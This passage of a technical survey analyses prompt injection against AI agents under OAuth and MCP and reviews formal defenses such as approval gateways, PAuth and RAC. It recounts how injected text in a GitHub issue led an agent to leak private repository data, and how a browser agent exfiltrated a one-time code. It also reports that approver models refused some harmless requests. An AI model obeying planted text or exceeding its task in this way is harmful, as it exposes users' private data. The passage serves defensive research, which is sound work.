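Lodderstedt suggests asking for the password on the same form as the consent, using a CAPTCHA, or sending the user a one-time code. Hossen didn't test any of these. A one-time code helps only if the agent can't read it. Hossen cites a 2025 disclosure by the browser company Brave about Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Instructions in a public comment led that agent to fetch a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it where the attacker could read it. A code sent to a phone that the agent can't access should be safer. Lodderstedt also suggests notifying the user of every approval, which at least lets them detect and undo a wrong one.

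### The GitHub demonstration

In the second case, the agent already has access, so there is no consent page. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with the repositories in its user's account.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published by a security company on May 26 of that year, describes the following demonstration:

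1. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and a public one that contained a simple Pacman game.
2. They filed an issue with injected text on the public repository, as any outsider could.
3. As the user, they asked the assistant Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues.
4. The agent read the issue, followed the text in it, and retrieved information from the private repositories.
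5. It then created a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, in the public repository. Anyone could read there about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs says that GitHub's server code had no flaw and that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by patching it. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private data because the server works on the user's account. Invariant Labs' report doesn't specify whether the server used an OAuth token or an access key the user had created by hand. The comparison with OAuth holds either way, because the credential was valid and covered every request.

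This was one demonstration on the researchers' own account, so it doesn't establish a success rate. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that developers can avoid the attack by checking each action, but that the researchers suspect many choose "always allow". A careful user would have had a good chance of noticing the attack, because the agent had no reason to open a private repository to answer a question about public issues.

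Invariant Labs proposes using software between the agent and the server to limit the agent to one repository per session. This rule would have blocked step 4, but it also blocks legitimate tasks that need two repositories. A token limited to the public repository would also have prevented this leak, though Invariant Labs considers such token permissions too rigid for many agents. The company sells the monitoring software it recommends, but the rule itself takes only a few lines of code.

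### Between honest and corrupted

A client in the 2016 model is either honest or corrupted, and the attacker fully controls a corrupted client for the rest of the run. The table compares these two kinds of client with a steered agent, based on a plain reading of the definitions.

| | Honest client | Steered agent | Corrupted client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its requests | Its program | The language model, under the influence of outsiders' text | The attacker |
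| Can the attacker take its keys and tokens? | No | Usually not, if the host keeps them from the model | Yes |
| Does it still check `state` and the issuer? | Yes | Yes, in the host's code | Only if the attacker wants it to |
| What the attacker can make it send | Only what its rules allow | Any request that its tools can make | Anything derivable from its state |
| How reliable the attacker's control is | No control | Depends on the model and the text | Complete |
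| How long the control lasts | Not applicable | Perhaps one session | Permanently |

Several recent papers describe a party of this middle kind. *What Guides the Agent* (2026) calls the agent "honest but vulnerable" because it doesn't intend to violate the user's goals but may mistake outside content for instructions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) trusts the software around the model and assumes that an attacker may compromise the model while it processes data from tools. It leaves out network attackers, who are central to the web model. *AgentRFC* (2026) covers both threats by adding prompt injection to the Dolev-Yao network attacker as a separate power.

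Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines the attacker more precisely. The attacker chooses which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. The attacker can't change the monitor that checks each call or the agent's plan, which a trusted component fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. The agents in both cases here appear to be among those excluded.

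Researchers who analyze security protocols have faced a similar problem in modeling people who make mistakes. *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) cites earlier work that distinguished infallible, fallible and untrained humans and included rules for errors such as entering a password on a malicious site. A steered agent resembles the fallible human, who can be talked into a wrong step without being the attacker's accomplice.

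### The 2016 definitions applied to the two cases

The authorization property in the 2016 proof concerns a value that Fett and colleagues write as:

`n = resourceOf(i, r, u)`

Here i is the authorization server, r is the client and u is the user. The secret value n stands for the data that this client can access for this user. The property limits when the attacker can learn n, but only if r is honest. Each client has its own n, even when two clients can access the same user's account.

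In the consent case, r is the attacker's client, so the property doesn't protect its n. The model also permits the agent's click. It allows any sequence of user actions, so the proof already covers runs in which an honest browser visits a malicious client, starts a flow and logs in. The model doesn't represent whether the user wanted this. On a plain reading, an agent that only follows links and submits genuine forms still counts as an honest browser, so the theorem holds even if the agent approves a client the user didn't want.

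This no longer works if the agent copies secrets from one site to another, as in the Comet disclosure. In the model, an honest browser keeps each site's secrets separate. Hossen points out that an agent can carry information between sites that the browser otherwise separates.

In the GitHub case, the user has good reason to trust the client r, but the attacker still learns the data. This is consistent with the theorem, because the agent didn't behave like an honest client in the model. An honest client retrieves the data and responds to the browser that took part in the flow, and it has no rule for publishing data wherever a language model chooses.

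The definition has another gap, which concerns actions. Fett and colleagues also use knowledge of n to represent the ability to act in the user's name, for example by posting on the user's Facebook wall. This makes sense for a stolen token, which lets a thief both read and write. But an outsider who gets an agent to delete an appointment may learn nothing. The value n stays secret, so the authorization property holds even though the outsider has changed the calendar.

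Session integrity might seem more relevant, because it concerns what the user set out to do. The first half of the formal property is, in slightly shortened form:

`endsOA(Q, b, r, i, t) ⇒ OASessions(ρ, b, r, i) ≠ ∅`

If a client obtains a resource from a server and responds to a browser, that browser must have started a flow with that client and server. Fett and colleagues explain this as the user having expressed a wish to start the flow. Formally, it means that a script from the client's page ran in the browser and sent the first request. An agent that clicks "connect" because of a stranger's note meets this condition, just as a user who meant to click does. The property covers only honest clients, so it doesn't apply to the attacker's client in Hossen's experiment.

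### What token binding and redirect checks still prevent

OAuth's defenses still protect an agent's tokens and codes against theft and misdelivery, as they do for any other client. The table compares these defenses with the two cases. The comparison is based on a reading of the rules, since neither study tested them.

| Defense | What it still prevents | Consent case | GitHub case |
|---|---|---|---|
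| Token binding | A thief using a copied token | The token would be bound to the attacker's own key | The host would prove that it has the key for each call |
| Audience restriction | A token working at the wrong server | The token would be for the right server | The token is for the right server |
| Exact redirect URI | A code going to an unregistered address | The attacker's client has registered its own address | No redirect takes place |
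| `state` and PKCE | Forged or injected codes | The attacker's client creates both values itself | No code is involved |
| Issuer check | A code going to the wrong authorization server | The code would go to the right one | No code is involved |

In the consent case, binding would even help the attacker slightly, by protecting the new token from other thieves.

In the DPoP standard, Fett and colleagues write that a valid proof isn't enough on its own for an access control decision. It shows that the sender has the key, but not why the sender made the request. If the token in the GitHub case had been bound to a key, the host would still have signed a new proof for every call the model chose, including the one that published the private data.

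The closest case to a steered agent is a malicious script inside a running client, which the standard leaves out of scope. Fett's *DPoP Attacker Model* notes that such a script needs no stolen token. A steered agent probably gives an attacker less than a script would. A script can use the client's key to sign proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker for later use, unless the server requires each proof to include a fresh value that the server supplied. A language model that only produces tool calls never handles the proofs, so the misuse should end when the agent stops.

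The FAPI 2.0 theorem has the same limit. If injected text steers the agent, an honest resource server would still release data only for a properly bound token. But the theorem's guarantee that the attacker can't obtain that data applies only if the client that holds the key stays honest.

Redirect checks were never meant to show that a client is trustworthy. Lodderstedt wrote in 2013 that an invalid redirect URI indicates an invalid client, but that a client with a valid URI may still be invalid. The document leaves the user to read the client's name on the consent page and decide whether to approve. In Hossen's experiment, the agent did this instead, and no person saw the page.

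### Treating the agent as corrupted

One way to handle the middle category is to treat every agent that reads text from outsiders as corrupted. The theorems still hold, because they allow any number of corrupted clients and browsers.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) argue for a similar standard. They consider a system well governed only if an agent can't exceed the authority someone explicitly delegated to it, even when an attacker fully controls its model. They treat token theft, which binding addresses, as a separate threat from the confused deputy. For the latter, they call for narrower permissions, prompt revocation and decisions made outside the model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells such controls, but the distinction between the two threats doesn't depend on its product.

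If an attacker controls the calendar assistant and it is counted as corrupted, the 2016 theorem still protects data that the same user has made available to a different, honest client. An organization that connects many agents to many services can use this guarantee to reason about how far the damage from one corrupted agent could spread.

If a steered assistant is modeled as a corrupted client, the theorem no longer protects anything the assistant itself can access. This also overstates the damage when an assistant serves many people, because the model corrupts a client as a whole. Text in one user's mailbox would normally steer only that user's session, but in the model the attacker gets the data of every user of the assistant, along with the client's secret. The theorem therefore gives the other users no assurance, even if the host isolates their sessions well.

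Treating a browser agent as corrupted affects only one user, but the loss of guarantees is more severe. The authorization and authentication properties both exclude users whose browser is corrupted, so that user loses these guarantees at every client and authorization server, including ones the agent has never visited.

The standard Dantuluri and Sundi propose also permits any misuse that stays within the delegated authority. The agent in the GitHub demonstration never exceeded the access its user had given it. A token for the public repository alone would have stopped it, but a user who wants help with both repositories has to grant access to both. The agent can then read from one and write to the other, and the token doesn't show the server which of these actions the user wanted.

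## Formal models and narrower permissions proposed for agents

A valid token doesn't show what the user asked for, and researchers have responded to this problem in two ways. Some build formal models in which the agent itself may work for the attacker. Others replace broad scopes with permissions for a single task, which a server or gateway checks on every call. Nearly all of this work dates from 2026.

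### Formal work on MCP

Maloyan and Namiot wrote in *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026) that no formal security analysis of the MCP specification existed. A December 2026 search of computer science preprints found no analysis of MCP's authorization flow in the Web Infrastructure Model, Tamarin or ProVerif. The search didn't cover theses, company reports or the main cryptology archive, so one may exist elsewhere.

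Maloyan and Namiot's study combines a close reading of a December 2024 version of the MCP specification, which had no OAuth rules yet, with experiments. It contains no symbolic proof. Among other things, they criticize MCP for letting servers declare their own capabilities without evidence and for not isolating servers from one another. In 847 scenarios with older language models, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time through MCP and 26.4% when the same tools were connected directly.

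The closest thing to a Tamarin analysis is in *Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents a system in which a language model drafts a structured description of a protocol, a person reviews it, and the system generates a Tamarin model from it. One of the paper's examples is session hijacking in MCP. Tamarin found both known attacks, in which an outsider either puts a message in a session's queue or impersonates the session's owner. It also showed that the modeled server could accept requests from unauthorized senders, because the server checked only the session identifier. The Python SDK had a similar flaw. But the example doesn't include the authorization flow, and MCP has since removed sessions.

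Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, model MCP as a transition system, meaning a set of states with labeled steps between them. A state records the open connections, what each agent knows and which permissions it has. The steps include listing tools, calling a tool and reading a resource, but not obtaining a token. They define four properties:

- **Tool integrity:** at every call, the tool's definition is the one the user approved.
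- **Data confinement:** data doesn't flow into a trust domain with a lower security level unless someone has authorized it. A trust domain is a group of servers under one policy.
- **Privilege boundedness:** an agent's effective permissions stay within those it was granted and those its active tools declare.
- **Context isolation:** what an agent learns from one server doesn't enter its calls to another without authorization.

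The two theorems concern whether software can check tool integrity and data confinement. It can check tool integrity by storing a hash of each tool's definition at approval and comparing hashes before each call. It can check data confinement if there are finitely many trust domains and security levels. Neither theorem shows that MCP has the property in question. Acharya and Gupta also note that a tool can change what it does without changing its definition, which a hash wouldn't reveal. Their proposed defense, MCPShield, hasn't been built, and its "91% coverage" means that its design includes countermeasures for 21 of the 23 attack types on their list.

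On a plain reading, data confinement wouldn't have stopped the GitHub leak, because both repositories were behind the same MCP server and the model treats communication within a trust domain as trusted. Context isolation requires tracing information through the language model, which Acharya and Gupta consider intractable at a fine level of detail.

### An approval the agent can't forge

Many agent products ask for approval before a risky call. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that approval protects the user only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it, and only if it covers exactly the action that then runs. MCP's form for asking the user a question doesn't meet the second condition. In their test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical confirmation requests.

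Their reference design, called ASU, puts a gateway on a separate machine between the agent and its tools:

1. The agent sends the gateway a tool call.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard description Δ and computes its hash h.
3. The user's phone displays a card that the gateway generated from Δ. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes h and the identifier of this approval.
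4. The agent repeats its request, and the gateway runs the stored Δ once. If the agent sends different arguments this time, the gateway rejects the request and nothing runs.

In the Tamarin model, the agent is the Dolev-Yao attacker. It chooses every call and every word of explanation, and it sees all signatures and all replies from the gateway. The result therefore needs no assumption about how the language model behaves. Tamarin proves that if Δ runs under an approval, the human approved Δ for that approval beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. The second result is unconditional. The first depends on three hypotheses, and Tamarin finds an attack when any of them is missing:

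| Hypothesis | Attack without it |
|---|---|
| The human decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation | The agent describes a payment of 500 to the attacker as a payment of 5 to a friend, and the human approves |
| Only the phone's owner can register the user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey and approves its own calls |
| The page that displays the card is honest | The page shows one action and has the phone sign another |

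The analysis contains 53 lemmas. All had the expected outcome, which for some was an attack on a deliberately weakened design.

A prover cannot establish the first hypothesis, because it is about human attention. Kodathala and colleagues tested it only with simulated approvers and language models, on 609 pairs of a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo, a standard test suite for prompt injection. When the simulated approver compared the displayed action with the task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time if the agent wrote the description and 3% with the trusted card. When the approver accepted the agent's explanation, the trusted card made no difference.

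They also had 15 language models act as approvers, as some products already do. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Attacks that flood the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against one simulated human, despite rate limits. The proof doesn't cover actions that the gateway's policy allows without asking.

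### Delegation and information flow

Kodathala and colleagues mention two other Tamarin analyses, one by Jiang et al. of agent payment protocols and one by Chen of a delegation protocol. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes Chen's protocol, AITH, which lets a person delegate authority to an agent, makes six checks on what the agent does, and can revoke the authority within a second. Chen verified five security theorems in Tamarin against a Dolev-Yao attacker. According to Tallam, the protocol let 79.5% of actions run autonomously, sent 6.1% to a human and blocked 14.4%. These figures don't show how often the checks made the right decision.

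Delegation is a problem for MCP because its OAuth tokens don't record who passed authority to whom. *AIP* (2026) describes an agent that hands part of a job to a specialist agent, which then calls an MCP tool. OAuth authenticates the specialist but doesn't record who delegated the job to it, and the first agent can't narrow its token before passing it on. A proof about a delegation chain can show that the authority came from the user and didn't expand along the way. To show that the user wanted a particular call, a proof would need a model that also represents the user's task.

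Another approach tracks where information comes from. Tallam summarizes Garby et al.'s LLMbda calculus, a small formal programming language with a built-in operation for calling a language model. The language tracks the security labels of data while a program runs. Garby et al. prove noninterference, which means untrusted inputs can't influence actions that require trusted ones. The theorem is "termination-insensitive", so it doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes.

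In the calendar example, the text of a stranger's invitation would be labeled untrusted. Systems of this kind normally give the same label to whatever the language model produces after reading it, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model resisting injection. But the assistant also can't act on the invitation, even for good reasons, unless someone explicitly allows it. Maloyan and Namiot measured a similar trade-off when they forbade all data flow between MCP servers. The success rate of cross-server attacks fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but task completion also fell, from 94.2% to 61.8%.

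### A formal definition of the confused deputy

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition of the confused deputy. A privilege (o, r) is a right r to an object o. A confused deputy occurs when, for some user U, deputy D and privilege (o, r):

- `(o, r) ∉ Priv(U)` and `(o, r) ∈ Priv(D)`
- U sends D a request, and as a consequence D executes (o, r)

The GitHub case seems to fit the definition if U is the stranger who filed the issue. The stranger couldn't read the private repositories, but the agent could, and it read them because of the issue. The account's owner, however, gave the agent its task and had every privilege the agent used, so a system that treats only the owner's prompt as a request would find no confused deputy.

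*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) proposes that each request carry its own authority and that every later step use only that authority. If a request carries permission to read A, a deputy that separately holds permission to write B can't write B as part of that request. The paper shows that this rules out mixing the request's authority with the deputy's own within one chain of steps. The deputy can still use its own privileges to start a new chain on a target that the request named. On a plain reading, the rule also wouldn't have helped the GitHub user if the request had carried all of the owner's access, so someone first has to narrow that access to the task.

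### Permissions derived from the task

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes PAuth, a system in which the user's task authorizes only the calls needed to carry it out. The paper notes that an OAuth scope can permit transfers but can't limit them to $100 for Bob. Rich Authorization Requests can set that limit, but they require every value to be known in advance, and a task may depend on a number that another server supplies later.

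Suppose a user writes that the agent should pay a quarter of their Citi card balance from their Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
2. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the call this bank should expect, called a natural-language slice. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`, on condition that the balance is over 1,000.
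4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 in a signed "envelope", which also records the call that produced the number.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature and the condition, computes 1,200 / 4 and accepts.

If the agent asks to transfer 301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user. The agent can't forge an envelope or alter the signed task, so the check is meant to work even if an attacker fully controls the agent. Hossen's service-side check in the consent experiment similarly compared requests with a list, but PAuth derives the permitted calls from the user's own words.

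Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them from AgentDojo. They also tested it on 634 calls that deviated from a task by changing an amount or recipient, using an unneeded tool or skipping a condition, and PAuth blocked them all. It completed 71 of the tasks as originally worded without an extra question to the user, and all 100 after the team filled in missing details. One original task, for example, was to add a colleague to "the necessary channels", and the revised version named the channels. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and found them correct.

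The blocked calls are good evidence that the enforcement works. They are weaker evidence that the translation works, because once the program is right, the remaining steps are exact matching. Sharma and colleagues describe their tasks as favorable because most were unambiguous and all the necessary tools were available.

Under PAuth, if the user asks for a list of open issues in a public repository, nothing in the task implies reading a private one, so on a plain reading the server would have questioned the GitHub agent's calls. PAuth has more difficulty with tasks that refer to text the agent hasn't read yet. If the user asks the agent to deal with the issues, the right calls depend on what the issues say. PAuth represents such unknown values with a placeholder that matches nothing, so the user has to approve any call that depends on one. The agent can instead look up the value first and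 add it to the task, highlighted, for the user to confirm, but the user has to check it carefully because the agent may be compromised.

There is also a cost in privacy, because every server involved sees the full text of the task.

### Checking a sequence of calls

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, put the check in the software that runs the agent, so MCP servers need no changes. Their main example is similar to the calendar assistant. An assistant has standing access to a calendar, mail and messages, but the user asks only for free meeting times. The assistant reads the calendar, searches the mail for context, finds a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Each call is within the assistant's standing permissions, but the sequence goes beyond what the user authorized, which the researchers call "authorization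 drift".

Their guard, RAC, allows a proposed call e only if it meets this condition, slightly shortened here:

`Consistent(e) ≡ LocalAllow(e) ∧ ValidOrigin(e) ∧ (RootOK(e, G) ∨ ValidLineage(e)) ∧ NoMorePermissive(e, B)`

G is the grant for this session, and B is the authority that remains after the steps accepted so far. The ordinary permissions must allow the call. Every resource it uses must come from the grant or from the verified output of an earlier step. The call must start directly from the grant or continue an accepted step, and its action, resource, purpose, delegation and conditions must all stay within B. In the example, RAC allows the calendar search and blocks the mail search, so the assistant never reaches the message.

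Zhang and colleagues show by induction that every call RAC lets through satisfies the condition. In their proof, the attacker can inject text and influence the model's plans but can't tamper with the guard, which all relevant calls must pass through. The grant comes from a separate trusted system. RAC assumes the grant already reflects what the user wants and doesn't check whether it is too broad.

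In the RAC paper's own benchmark of 1,248 workflows, RAC blocked all 1,008 that it should have, while the best simpler method missed 509. The benchmark's correct answers were derived from the same conditions that RAC enforces, so this result mainly shows that the code matches its specification. A second test used plans that a language model wrote without any information about RAC. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 unauthorized steps in that test, or 92.8%, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. Most of RAC's misses involved notes or earlier results whose origin the test data didn't fully record. In a test with a real MCP file server, RAC stopped nine calls from a set of prepared plans before they reached the server. Without RAC, five unsafe changes to files went through.

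### Resources that an agent acquires

Some calls give an agent new authority, for example by renting a server, opening an account or obtaining a credential that it can use for later actions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment, the order and the OAuth scope are all valid, but the provider returns an administrator credential with network access. The paper proves that a monitor with access only to the transaction records can't reliably detect this mismatch, because identical records can accompany different resources.

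Their design therefore treats buying something and being allowed to use it as separate decisions. A new resource goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. Software then determines what the resource can actually do from the provider's authenticated records. Finally, a monitor checks it against a policy, together with everything else the agent already holds. This allows rules about combinations, such as that an agent may hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing, but not both. A policy Φ must satisfy:

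`Φ(H₂) ∧ H₁ ⪯ H₂ ⟹ Φ(H₁)`

H₁ and H₂ are sets of active resources with their connections, and H₁ ⪯ H₂ means that H₁ results from removing or restricting parts of H₂. If a policy permits a set, it must also permit any reduced version of that set.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties. One is that a refund doesn't count as giving up the resource, since a refunded credential may still work. In their model, the attacker controls the agent's planning, so the proofs don't rely on the language model. The proofs require eleven assumptions, including that every acquisition and every later use passes through the monitored system, the provider's records are authentic, and the policy's rules are implemented correctly.

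In tests, the reference implementation accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The team also connected MCP clients to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers defined these cases in advance, so the tests don't measure how often agents acquire too much authority in practice.

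### From a sentence to a policy

The results differ in what they cover, and each depends on someone or something to state which actions are permitted.

| Work | What the result covers | Who or what states the permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Gupta | Whether software can check two properties | Security labels and earlier approvals |
| Kodathala and colleagues | The protocol between the gateway and the user's phone | The user, one action at a time |
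| Sharma and colleagues | Each server's check of incoming calls | A language model that translates the user's task |
| Zhang and colleagues | The guard's check before each call | A grant from a separate trusted system |
| Zhu and Wang | The control of newly acquired resources | A policy signed by whoever issues the grant |

None of these works proves that the permitted actions match what the user intended. PAuth comes closest to the user's intent because it starts from the user's sentence, but no proof covers the translation of that sentence into permitted actions. Sharma and colleagues assume that the server's language model works correctly and that the user reviews every task carefully.

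The PAuth paper argues that translation errors are rarely dangerous. PAuth blocks every call that no rule permits, so a wrong rule usually causes an unnecessary question and permits a bad call only if the call happens to match it. This argument is convincing for a wrong account number, but less so for a missing condition. If the translation left out the words "over $1,000", Chase would accept the payment at any balance and wouldn't stop an agent that ignored the condition. The four language models in the paper's tests made no such mistakes.

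Li and colleagues found more errors in a harder task, translating descriptions of security protocols into formal models. They compared 18 models generated with GPT-5.5 to versions written by experts, scoring full agreement as 1. The generated models scored 0.71 for where values come from and 0.48 for the checks that each party performs. These scores don't apply to short requests like the bank payment, and newer language models may do better. But a missing check is hard to catch afterward because Tamarin treats the model it receives as correct, just as PAuth's verifier does with its rules. Li and colleagues therefore have a person review the draft model before Tamarin runs, with the most doubtful and consequential parts highlighted.
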